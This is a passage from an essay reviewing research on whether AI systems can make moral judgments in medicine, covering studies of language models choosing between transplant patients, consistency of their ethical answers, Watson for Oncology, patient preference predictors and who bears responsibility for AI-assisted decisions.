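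The researchers also let participants flip a coin. People used this option in every kind of case, but the models hardly used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. If some patients are on a par in Chang's sense, a doctor will not learn this from a model that always picks one patient.

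In the 14-pair experiment, about 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 per cent of Llama 3.3's and 6 per cent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The human figure measures disagreement between people, so it doesn't show how consistent each person is. A better comparison is with Boerstler's participants, who changed their own answers to controversial cases 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The cases differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these models are more consistent than a person when asked exactly the same question in the same setting. The models were also tested with the surrounding questions removed, but no one gave Boerstler's participants that test.

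Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small models further on people's choices. They used 30 decisions from each of 132 people for training and another 10 from each for testing. The best of the four models, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58 per cent of the test decisions before this training and 77 per cent afterwards. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns branching rules, did slightly better at 78 per cent. No program that saw only the patients' features could have predicted every decision, because different people chose differently between similar patients.

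When people could also flip a coin instead of choosing, the extra training taught the models to flip it roughly as often as people did, but not to recognise what makes people hesitate. More than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Training on 3,960 examples, which contained choices but no reasons, was enough to change how the models treated drinkers and patients with dependents. Different choices would presumably have changed the models in a different direction. This supports the view that a model's priorities are borrowed, at least in the sense that whoever supplies the examples can replace those priorities without persuading anyone.

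### From blame to treatment

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested twelve newer models on a single moral question: if a patient's own behaviour contributed to an illness, should that affect who gets treated? The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all released in April 2026. Seven ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, making 19 versions in total. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

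The main cases came from an earlier survey of people. Two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patient A has no unhealthy habits. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, but has stopped. The doctor expects that either patient would recover equally well and live equally long with the kidney, so there is no medical reason to prefer A, and the patients differ only in their past habits.

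Among people, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to A, 3.2 per cent gave it to B, and the rest decided at random. The models decided at random in 82.6 per cent of trials, though Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials, which is hard to justify on any principle because nothing in the case favours B.

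The models did blame B. In a related set of cases, they rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. The versions with reasoning also matched people on whether B was responsible for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. Both groups held B less responsible for missing out if B had given up the habit after the diagnosis. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between these ratings and the random choices a judgment-consequence gap.

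They describe this gap in two ways that do not fit together well. They call it a failure to translate moral knowledge into action, but they also say that the models are consistent and apply a different principle, that blame should not decide who gets treated. The second description fits the results better. The models rated choosing on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9), and then did not choose on that basis. Many doctors would agree with that decision. The gap shows that the models' answers differ from those of most people surveyed, who could be wrong.

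### Patients who could not have known

The same experiment varied whether the patients knew about the risk of kidney failure when they chose whether to smoke, drink or take drugs. In some cases they knew. In others they did not know, could not easily have found out, and lived among people who did not know either. The table gives average agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two columns of figures also include an intermediate condition, in which the patients did not know but could easily have found out.

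| Statement | People | Models | Models, risk known | Models, risk not knowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out on the kidney was B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

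People's average answers changed by at most 0.61 points between the conditions, and the original survey reported these differences as non-significant. The models' answers changed by up to 3 points, and the share of trials in which they chose A fell from 24.2 to 7.5 per cent. On most accounts of responsibility, unavoidable ignorance is an excuse, so the models responded to a morally relevant change that had little effect on people's answers.

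If the patients had been told that smoking did not cause kidney failure, the models blamed B about as little as when B could not have known. It made little difference whether the false advice came from a person or an AI system. The models took account of these facts from a written description, whereas MedEthEx could take account of the neighbour's similar story about poisoned tablets only if a nurse first lowered the autonomy score.

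Some versions also distinguished blame from medical benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial that involved smoking. In hip replacement cases, where it was told that smoking raises the risk of infection after surgery, it chose the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time. But only a few versions changed in this way, and the average difference between the three kinds of treatment was not statistically significant.

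### Rewording the question

Hosseini and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the "decide randomly" option had produced the result, by testing three other wordings on five of the models. The models chose the option in 79 per cent of trials with the original wording, 78 per cent with "leave it to chance", 74 per cent with "flip a coin" and 59 per cent with "decline to choose". That last drop makes sense, because flipping a coin gives each patient an equal chance, while declining leaves both without a decision.

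Whether the questions shared a conversation mattered more than their exact wording. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices across all 19 versions fell from 83 to 64 per cent. Random choice remained the most common answer, as the researchers stress, but a fall of 19 points is large for a change unrelated to either patient. What looked like a firm commitment to equal chances seems to have come partly from the models' earlier answers in the same conversation.

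These results seem to conflict with those of Dickerson and colleagues, whose models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the earlier patients differed in age, health or dependents, which gave the models an accepted reason to choose. This explanation is plausible, and would mean that the models distinguish acceptable reasons for choosing a patient from unacceptable ones. It fits the results on drinking less well, since the older models often chose the lighter drinker even when the patients differed in nothing else. Those models may have assumed that heavy drinking would shorten the patient's life. The later study ruled out that assumption by stating that both patients had the same prospects. The two studies also used mostly different models, so newer training could explain some of the change.

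### Whether the stated reasons explain the choices

Models with a reasoning mode produce text that looks like deliberation. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 of these texts from five models and found 279 in which the model rated B highly responsible but still decided at random. In 97 per cent of those 279, the stated reasons fit the choice, because the text acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness or equal treatment as a reason to set it aside.

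This evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. A keyword search did most of the classifying, and almost any explanation of a random choice will mention fairness. The two OpenAI models supplied only an explanation written for the user, because OpenAI does not release their intermediate text. Even a complete record would not show whether the sentence about fairness led to the choice or merely accompanied it. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence, or changing it to say the opposite, and letting the model continue from there. If the choice stayed the same, the stated reason did not determine it.

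The seven models that ran both with and without reasoning held B more responsible for missing out on the kidney when they used reasoning, by an average of 0.56 points out of 5. But they also decided at random more often, in 88 per cent of trials compared with 81.5 per cent without reasoning. Two models accounted for most of the increase in random decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A in 33 per cent of trials without reasoning and in 2 per cent with it.

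Hosseini and colleagues accept that training on human feedback may encourage random choices, because it penalises replies that could look discriminatory. They doubt this explains everything, since the models also call choices based on blame unfair and decide at random more often when they reason. But training that rewards even-handed choices would probably also reward even-handed opinions and reasoning. Comparing the same models before and after this training would provide better evidence, but the study does not include this comparison.

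### Contradictory answers

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's answers to the same moral problem. They tested three small models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The results may not apply to today's leading systems, which are far more capable.

Two of the four problems concern care or medicine. In one, a woman dying with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the shops. In the other, a hospital director can fund either pain relief for ten dying children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. For each problem, the researchers wrote three questions about duties, three about consequences and three about character. They never asked the models to adopt a moral theory. They translated the answers into logical formulas, with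 help from another AI system, and checked whether any two answers in the same set of three conflicted.

The highest reported contradiction rate is 78 per cent, or 7 conflicts among 9 pairs of answers, for the dementia case in the language of duties. Across all the problems, the published tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent, and most combinations of model, problem and theory had none. GPT-OSS-20B had no conflicts in the hospital director's case.

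Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. In the worked example for the dementia case, Nokhiz and colleagues ask Llama whether it is right to lie to the mother and, in a separate question, whether it is right to tell her the truth. Llama says both times that it depends, citing motives and consequences in one answer and the need to weigh honesty against protecting her from harm in the other. They count this as an inconsistency because the logical translations do not match. A nurse who gave the same two answers would seem evasive, but she would not be contradicting herself.

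The study did not ask people the same questions, so it can't show whether the models contradict themselves more than people do. Earlier research on medical treatments found that people's ethical rankings can reverse when the form of the question changes. A model that changes its ranking when a question stresses mercy instead of integrity might be no worse than a committee that changes its ranking after a moving speech.

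### Advice that people find useful

A model can give useful moral advice without having its own stable ranking of priorities. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*. The study used twenty of these questions, all of which appeared after GPT-4's release and concerned everyday life rather than medicine. GPT-4 received a sample of Appiah's writing so that readers would not be choosing on style alone.

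In a pilot study in the autumn of 2023, members of the public, business students and a panel of academics and clergy read the advice without knowing who had written it. They rated the two sources about equally useful. Participants who had to choose between them picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The panel picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but the panel was so small that this could easily be chance.

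The main experiment tested whether 642 people would accept such advice. Before seeing any, 72.6 per cent preferred to get it from a human expert. Among people who saw both pieces of advice with their sources named, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, falling to 46.3 per cent when the sources were hidden.

The first drop is hard to interpret because the question also changed. One group said whom they would rather ask, while the other said which advice was more useful to the reader. Someone could find GPT-4's advice more useful and still prefer to take a moral problem to a person. The comparison between named and hidden sources is easier to interpret, and it suggests that knowing the source lowered the model's score by about seven percentage points.

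GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of current models' advice. They also measure whether people found the advice useful, not whether it was right. That difference matters if the advice is inconsistent. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas like the trolley problem, and the advice influenced users' moral judgments more than they realized. A doctor who asks twice and gets conflicting but well-argued answers might notice the inconsistency, but most people probably ask only once.

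### Consistency and caring

Sceptics can accept that models may become perfectly consistent and still deny that they make moral judgments. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, write that "performance must not be mistaken for competence". They think developers can tune a model to reflect the values of a culture or religion without giving it any understanding of them. Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiment, but consistency alone is a weak test, because the card on the bed rail that reads "accept his refusal" is also perfectly consistent and makes no judgment.

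The card would also give the same verdict if the man had refused because of a lie about poisoned tablets. Language models do better than the card, because they changed their ratings when a patient could not have known the risk. Having a priority seems to require a verdict that stays the same when only the label or wording changes, but can change when a morally relevant fact does. By that standard, the models that chose whoever was called Patient A had no priority between those patients. The newer models' preference for equal chances comes closer to meeting it, although that preference weakened noticeably outside a long conversation. People do not fully meet the standard either, but nobody concludes that they have no moral priorities.

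A model might meet this standard and still be unable to revise its priorities in response to good reasons. The researchers did not argue with the models in any of these experiments, which Hosseini and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study. Researchers could test this ability by giving a model a good objection to random allocation and an equally well-written bad one, then checking whether only the good one changes its answer.

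Even success on that test would not satisfy someone who thinks judgment requires caring. Bisson and colleagues imagine an AI system managing the treatment of a 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer. He wants a third round of aggressive treatment, which would probably bring him severe side effects and little extra time. The system could put his safety first and recommend comfort care, or put his wishes first and give him the treatment, whose side effects might kill him. A caring doctor might make either choice, so we cannot tell from the ranking whether the system cares about him. Its later behavior would be better evidence, such as whether it noticed without a prompt that he had stopped eating and asked whether he still wanted to go on.

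## The view that computers may advise but not set the priorities

A hospital may be able to use a computer's ranking as advice without settling whether the ranking is a moral judgment, provided that people choose the priorities behind it and take responsibility for what happens to the patient. On this view, staff might learn something from the computer even if it does not care about the man who refuses his antibiotic.

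### Competence and basic values

James Moor defended an early version of this position in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He treats the quality of a computer's decisions as an empirical matter. Before handing over a decision, he says, people should ask exactly what the computer is competent to do and how anyone has shown it. He imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only worked out which 20 per cent of the employees have the least seniority.

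When people dispute which decisions are correct, Moor relies more on a computer's justifications than on its track record, as he does in his later work. His medical example is MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could show a doctor how it had reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. MYCIN might have picked the right antibiotic for our patient, but it had no rule about whether to keep offering the drug after he refused it.

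Weizenbaum thought computers would always be outsiders to human affairs and would therefore make decisions on unacceptable grounds. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat an isolated community better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never has one.

Moor also rejects three stricter rules, which would bar computers from making decisions that people want to make themselves, make better, or cannot override. He thinks breaking each rule could sometimes have much better consequences. For example, he sees a persuasive case for removing people's ability to override computer drivers in a world where the computers drove far more safely and accidents soared whenever people took over.

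Moor's one limit is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. We use these values to evaluate every other decision, so if a computer changed them, we would have no further standard for judging whether the change was for the better. Moor thinks this leaves computers plenty to do, because people rarely revise their basic values.

In medicine, however, people may agree for decades on which values matter and still have to rank them again for each patient. If every such ranking counts as setting priorities, Moor's limit excludes computers from the very cases in which staff want advice. If only the general ranking counts, somebody has to state it precisely enough for a computer to apply, which McDowell thought nobody could do. One possible compromise, based on MedEthEx, is for people to judge some cases and then check the principle that the program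 extracts from them.

### Values inside technical choices

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) replies that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions.

Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, shows how a computer meant to advise doctors can also set the priorities. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, quote a description of how it worked. Watson took details such as age, test results and the stage of the cancer from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them. It then used its training by oncologists at a New York cancer centre to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked the options by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live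 without the cancer coming back. Doctors could look up side effects such as vomiting, but these did not determine the order.

Ranking treatments this way puts time without cancer above how the patient feels during treatment. A patient could reasonably disagree with that priority, but she might never hear about it because it looks like a choice of statistic. The usual tests of the program would not reveal it either, because they measure agreement with oncologists, and oncologists who also put survival first would agree with Watson whether or not their patients did. Early studies in India and Thailand compared Watson's recommendations with those of local oncologists, counting a match if the oncologists' choice was green or amber. Agreement was, for example, 96.4 per cent for lung cancer cases in one study and 76 per cent for breast cancer cases in the other.

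Johnson's reply is a good objection to the idea that a computer has no values until somebody adds them. But people chose disease-free survival, and could have chosen something else or asked patients. Moor's limit can still apply as a duty to look for such choices both before a program goes into use and afterwards, since METHAD's designers found its tendency to override competent patients only by examining its output.

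### Letting each patient set the priorities

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, would let each patient set the priorities. She warns that fixed and hidden value judgments in programs like Watson could take medicine back towards paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for patients with little regard for what patients want. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's values and goals and help doctors and patients discuss them. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she rejects Di Nucci's description of her argument as technophobic alarm and says such systems bring opportunities as well as risks.

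Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish supporting a decision from making it, and say that Watson, at least in theory, supports decisions. They add that because Watson produces its own ranked list, a hospital could give it anything from very little influence to full control.

The simplest value-flexible program would ask a patient how much discomfort she would accept for each extra month of life, and rank her treatments accordingly. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a case where this might not be enough. Alice prefers a longer life to a comfortable one, but only if chemotherapy will let her live to see her granddaughter. Suppose the baby is due in five months. Four months of chemotherapy and sickness may be worth nothing to her, but a fifth would be worth a great deal, so no fixed value per month describes what she wants. Somebody would have to ask Alice what she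 wants the time for, because the program would need to know about the baby.

Patients can set the priorities only where the consequences fall mainly on them. Two patients who need the same kidney cannot both decide who gets it. The rule that a patient's own values should decide is itself a priority that no patient chose. In the antibiotic case, a value-flexible adviser would presumably tell the staff to respect the man's faith. It would not settle how thoroughly they should first check that he understands the consequences of refusing, because that depends on what they owe him as well as on what he values.

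### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some patients are unconscious or too ill to say what they value. A surrogate, often a relative, then tries to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that surrogates often get this wrong and find the task very stressful.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the patient preference predictor, a program to help make treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as their age, religion and occupation. A statistical model would then estimate what the patient would probably want. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, critics object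 that the decision should reflect the patient's own values, not those of people with similar characteristics.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a personalized version, the P4. It would be a language model further trained on text by or about the patient, which might include his emails or social media posts. The P4 suits the middle position well because it would predict a fact, what the patient would have chosen, and people have already decided that this fact matters by adopting substituted judgment.

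Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that language models sometimes give contradictory answers depending on how someone words the question. Doctors would not rely on a daughter whose answer about keeping her father on a ventilator changed with the wording of their question. A P4 might also repeat the most common view in its original training data in the patient's favourite phrases.

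Contradictions are easier to catch than a bias toward the common view. Software could put the question in ten different ways and decline to predict if the answers conflicted, but a model that always fell back on the common view would pass this check. Suppose that 98 of 100 unconscious patients with a dangerous infection would want an antibiotic and two would refuse it on religious grounds. A program that always predicts "treat" is 98 per cent accurate but wrong about the two patients who most needed a personal prediction. A better test would use people with unusual wishes who can still speak for themselves, and compare the P4 with the same model without access to their writings. Starke and Jox complained in 2024 that nobody had tested preference predictors.

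The obvious comparison is with surrogates, who set a fairly low standard. Starke and Jox cite research with hypothetical cases in which fewer than 70 per cent of surrogates predicted the patient's preference accurately. But relatives know things that patients never type. A man may have posted about cycling every weekend for ten years without writing about whether he would want to live if he could no longer walk.

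Starke and Jox go further and argue that even an accurate P4 would not respect a patient's autonomy, because only another autonomous agent, who understands the patient's reasons, can fully do that. This argument seems too strong, because a written advance directive is not an agent either, yet a doctor can respect a patient by following one. They are more convincing when they recommend advance care planning, in which people discuss their wishes while they still can. A record of such a discussion would be better evidence than a prediction, but many of the patients a P4 is meant for never had one.

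### What an adviser can explain

Some large hospitals employ clinical ethicists to advise staff on difficult cases. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, argue against replacing these ethicists with programs like MedEthEx and METHAD. They describe a real patient, a 17-year-old boy who had been HIV-positive since birth. While in hospital for something minor, he grew tired of medical interventions and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. He clearly understood his situation. The nurses were distressed both by the danger to his health and by the thought of forcing the drugs on him.

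The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient's refusal of treatment to save his life, especially if a single dose is enough. But this boy would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and they could not help him in the long run unless he cooperated. The team left knowing what to do and how to explain it to his family.

Byrnes and Robinson think a program could at best have reported that autonomy outweighed beneficence. They compare this to explaining a team's victory by saying that it scored more points. METHAD can display its weights and MedEthEx can display its rule, but neither can give a reason why one consideration should outweigh the other.

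This is a fair criticism of both programs, although the ethicist may not have met the same standard herself. She explained her judgment by citing how often he would need the treatment and how little forcing him could achieve. A program given those facts could cite them too. If a colleague had then asked why the remaining benefit did not justify using force twice a day, the ethicist would eventually have had to rely on something like Ross's considered opinion.

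A hospital could also ask a language model to explain another program's recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. The reasons might be true, but they are not why he recommended the operation. One could answer that the patient mainly needs to know whether the operation is right for her, and that another doctor could check the reasons whatever the first one's motives. But someone who looks for reasons after choosing can usually find some. Staff could guard against this by also asking the language model to defend the opposite recommendation. They should not be reassured by either defence if both seem equally good.

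### Advice that staff may reject

Byrnes and Robinson's second objection is a dilemma. If staff may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it wastes time. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation, for example if a typing error leads the program to advise forcing the drugs on the boy. Employing ethicists to check each recommendation would remove the saving that made the program attractive.

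Advice that people are free to reject is more useful than the first half of the dilemma implies. Suppose that, in choices between two actions, the staff alone would be right 70 per cent of the time and the program 75 per cent, and that their mistakes were independent. With these invented figures, they would agree in 60 per cent of cases and be right in seven-eighths of those. In the other 40 per cent, the disagreement would give the staff a reason to think again or call an ethicist, who could skip the cases where staff and program agreed. This check would miss the 7.5 per cent of all cases in which both were wrong.

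Real gains would be smaller, because the mistakes would not be independent. Byrnes and Robinson point out that the program's verdict depends on how the staff describe the case. They also observe that people can argue with a human ethicist, who can learn details that no form has room for. Both points are reasons to prefer the ethicist when one is available.

The benefit disappears if the staff look at the program's answer first and adopt it. They would then be right 75 per cent of the time, and the hospital's records would show perfect agreement between staff and program. Staff can guard against this by writing down their own verdict, with reasons, before they see the program's.

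### Who answers for the decision

Moor holds that a computer can cause an outcome but cannot be morally or legally responsible for it, so people have a continuing duty to question its competence and its use. Which people have that duty is less obvious. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, separates original decisions, such as writing a hospital's triage guidelines, from derivative ones that apply them. In her example, a nurse follows the guidelines and gives low priority to a young woman with chest pain, who has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible. She would allow computers to make derivative decisions only if a person stands behind the original one and accepts responsibility for what the computer does.

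A learned system complicates this, because nobody wrote its weights. But whoever decided to use it on the ward could still be held responsible for testing it properly.

Nursing organisations tend to place responsibility with nurses. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* reports that the American Nurses Association holds nurses accountable for outcomes when they use AI, and cites research in which nurses were generally unsure who was ultimately responsible. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and be held to account. They want nurses to remain the primary moral agents and use AI as a resource, and they warn that people who rely on it too heavily may lose some of their moral agency.

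Accountability of this kind is fair only if nurses can in practice reject the advice. Byrnes and Robinson note that the more authority a hospital gives a program, the less its staff have. Ulrich and colleagues expect nurses to justify their decisions when they depart from an AI recommendation. But a nurse who has to write an explanation only when she disagrees has a good reason to agree, particularly at the end of a shift, so it would be fairer to ask for reasons either way.

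Starke and Jox predict that surrogates will defer to a predictor once it has proved more accurate than relatives. They doubt that a relative will then be able, or even allowed, to choose differently. They also expect distressed families and doctors to welcome a way to avoid a terrible decision.

People may accept a machine's moral verdict whether or not it amounts to a judgment, so the circumstances in which they accept it matter. ChatGPT's advice swayed people in the 2023 experiment on trolley dilemmas. But neither that study nor the one on GPT-4's everyday moral advice tested nurses using a computer's advice while a patient waited, so both are weak evidence about hospitals.

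Laws and guidelines often rely on keeping a "human in the loop". *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that this person's role remains unclear, and proposes that patients help to interpret a program's output instead of just consenting to the result. Junior staff may know what to do but lack the courage to do it. According to *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, few papers consider how nurses acquire the courage to challenge an algorithm when a patient's welfare requires it. Hospitals could measure the problem by including some plainly bad recommendations in training exercises and counting how many staff reject them.

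### The costs of leaving computers out

Excluding computers would leave some moral decisions to people who are tired, biased or without help. Byrnes and Robinson acknowledge that a program would cost less than trained ethicists and would appeal to managers of rural or underfunded hospitals. Without a program, a night nurse in such a hospital may get no advice at all. Telemedicine is another option, and Byrnes and Robinson cite work on using it to provide ethics consultations to rural hospitals. A remote ethicist might be the better choice for the 17-year-old's nurses, who had time to talk, but would be less useful to staff who have only ten minutes.

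Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between delegating strategically, to get better results, and delegating economically, to save resources. They think only the strategic reason could justify giving a program control over cancer treatment. A hospital that buys an ethics program because it is cheap therefore has no reason yet to let it decide anything, although the program's advice may still be better than none.

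The case for computers is different when doctors ration care. In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal imagines two emergency patients who need a brain scan at the same time, one with a suspected stroke and the other with possible bleeding in the skull after a car accident. Everyone accepts that the more urgent case should go first, but that doesn't settle which case is more urgent. The doctors may disagree about the prognosis. Each also feels a duty to his own patient and may exaggerate the danger to get her scanned. The order can then depend on which doctor a patient saw, and the patient who waits may never learn that anyone made a choice.

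Segal argues that an algorithm could apply the agreed priorities in the same way to everyone, make clear to patients that rationing is taking place and give them a procedure for appeal. He leaves society to set the priorities, so his proposal is a version of the middle position. He presents no data and accepts that nobody should rely on such algorithms until the technology has matured considerably.

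Consistency can also spread bias, because a biased algorithm could disadvantage the same kind of patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a prejudiced doctor harms only the patients he sees. But investigators can run an algorithm on thousands of pairs of patients who differ only in race or income, as the kidney researchers proposed to do, and then correct it. Nobody can test a doctor's overnight decisions this way, and many of them leave no record that he was rationing anything.
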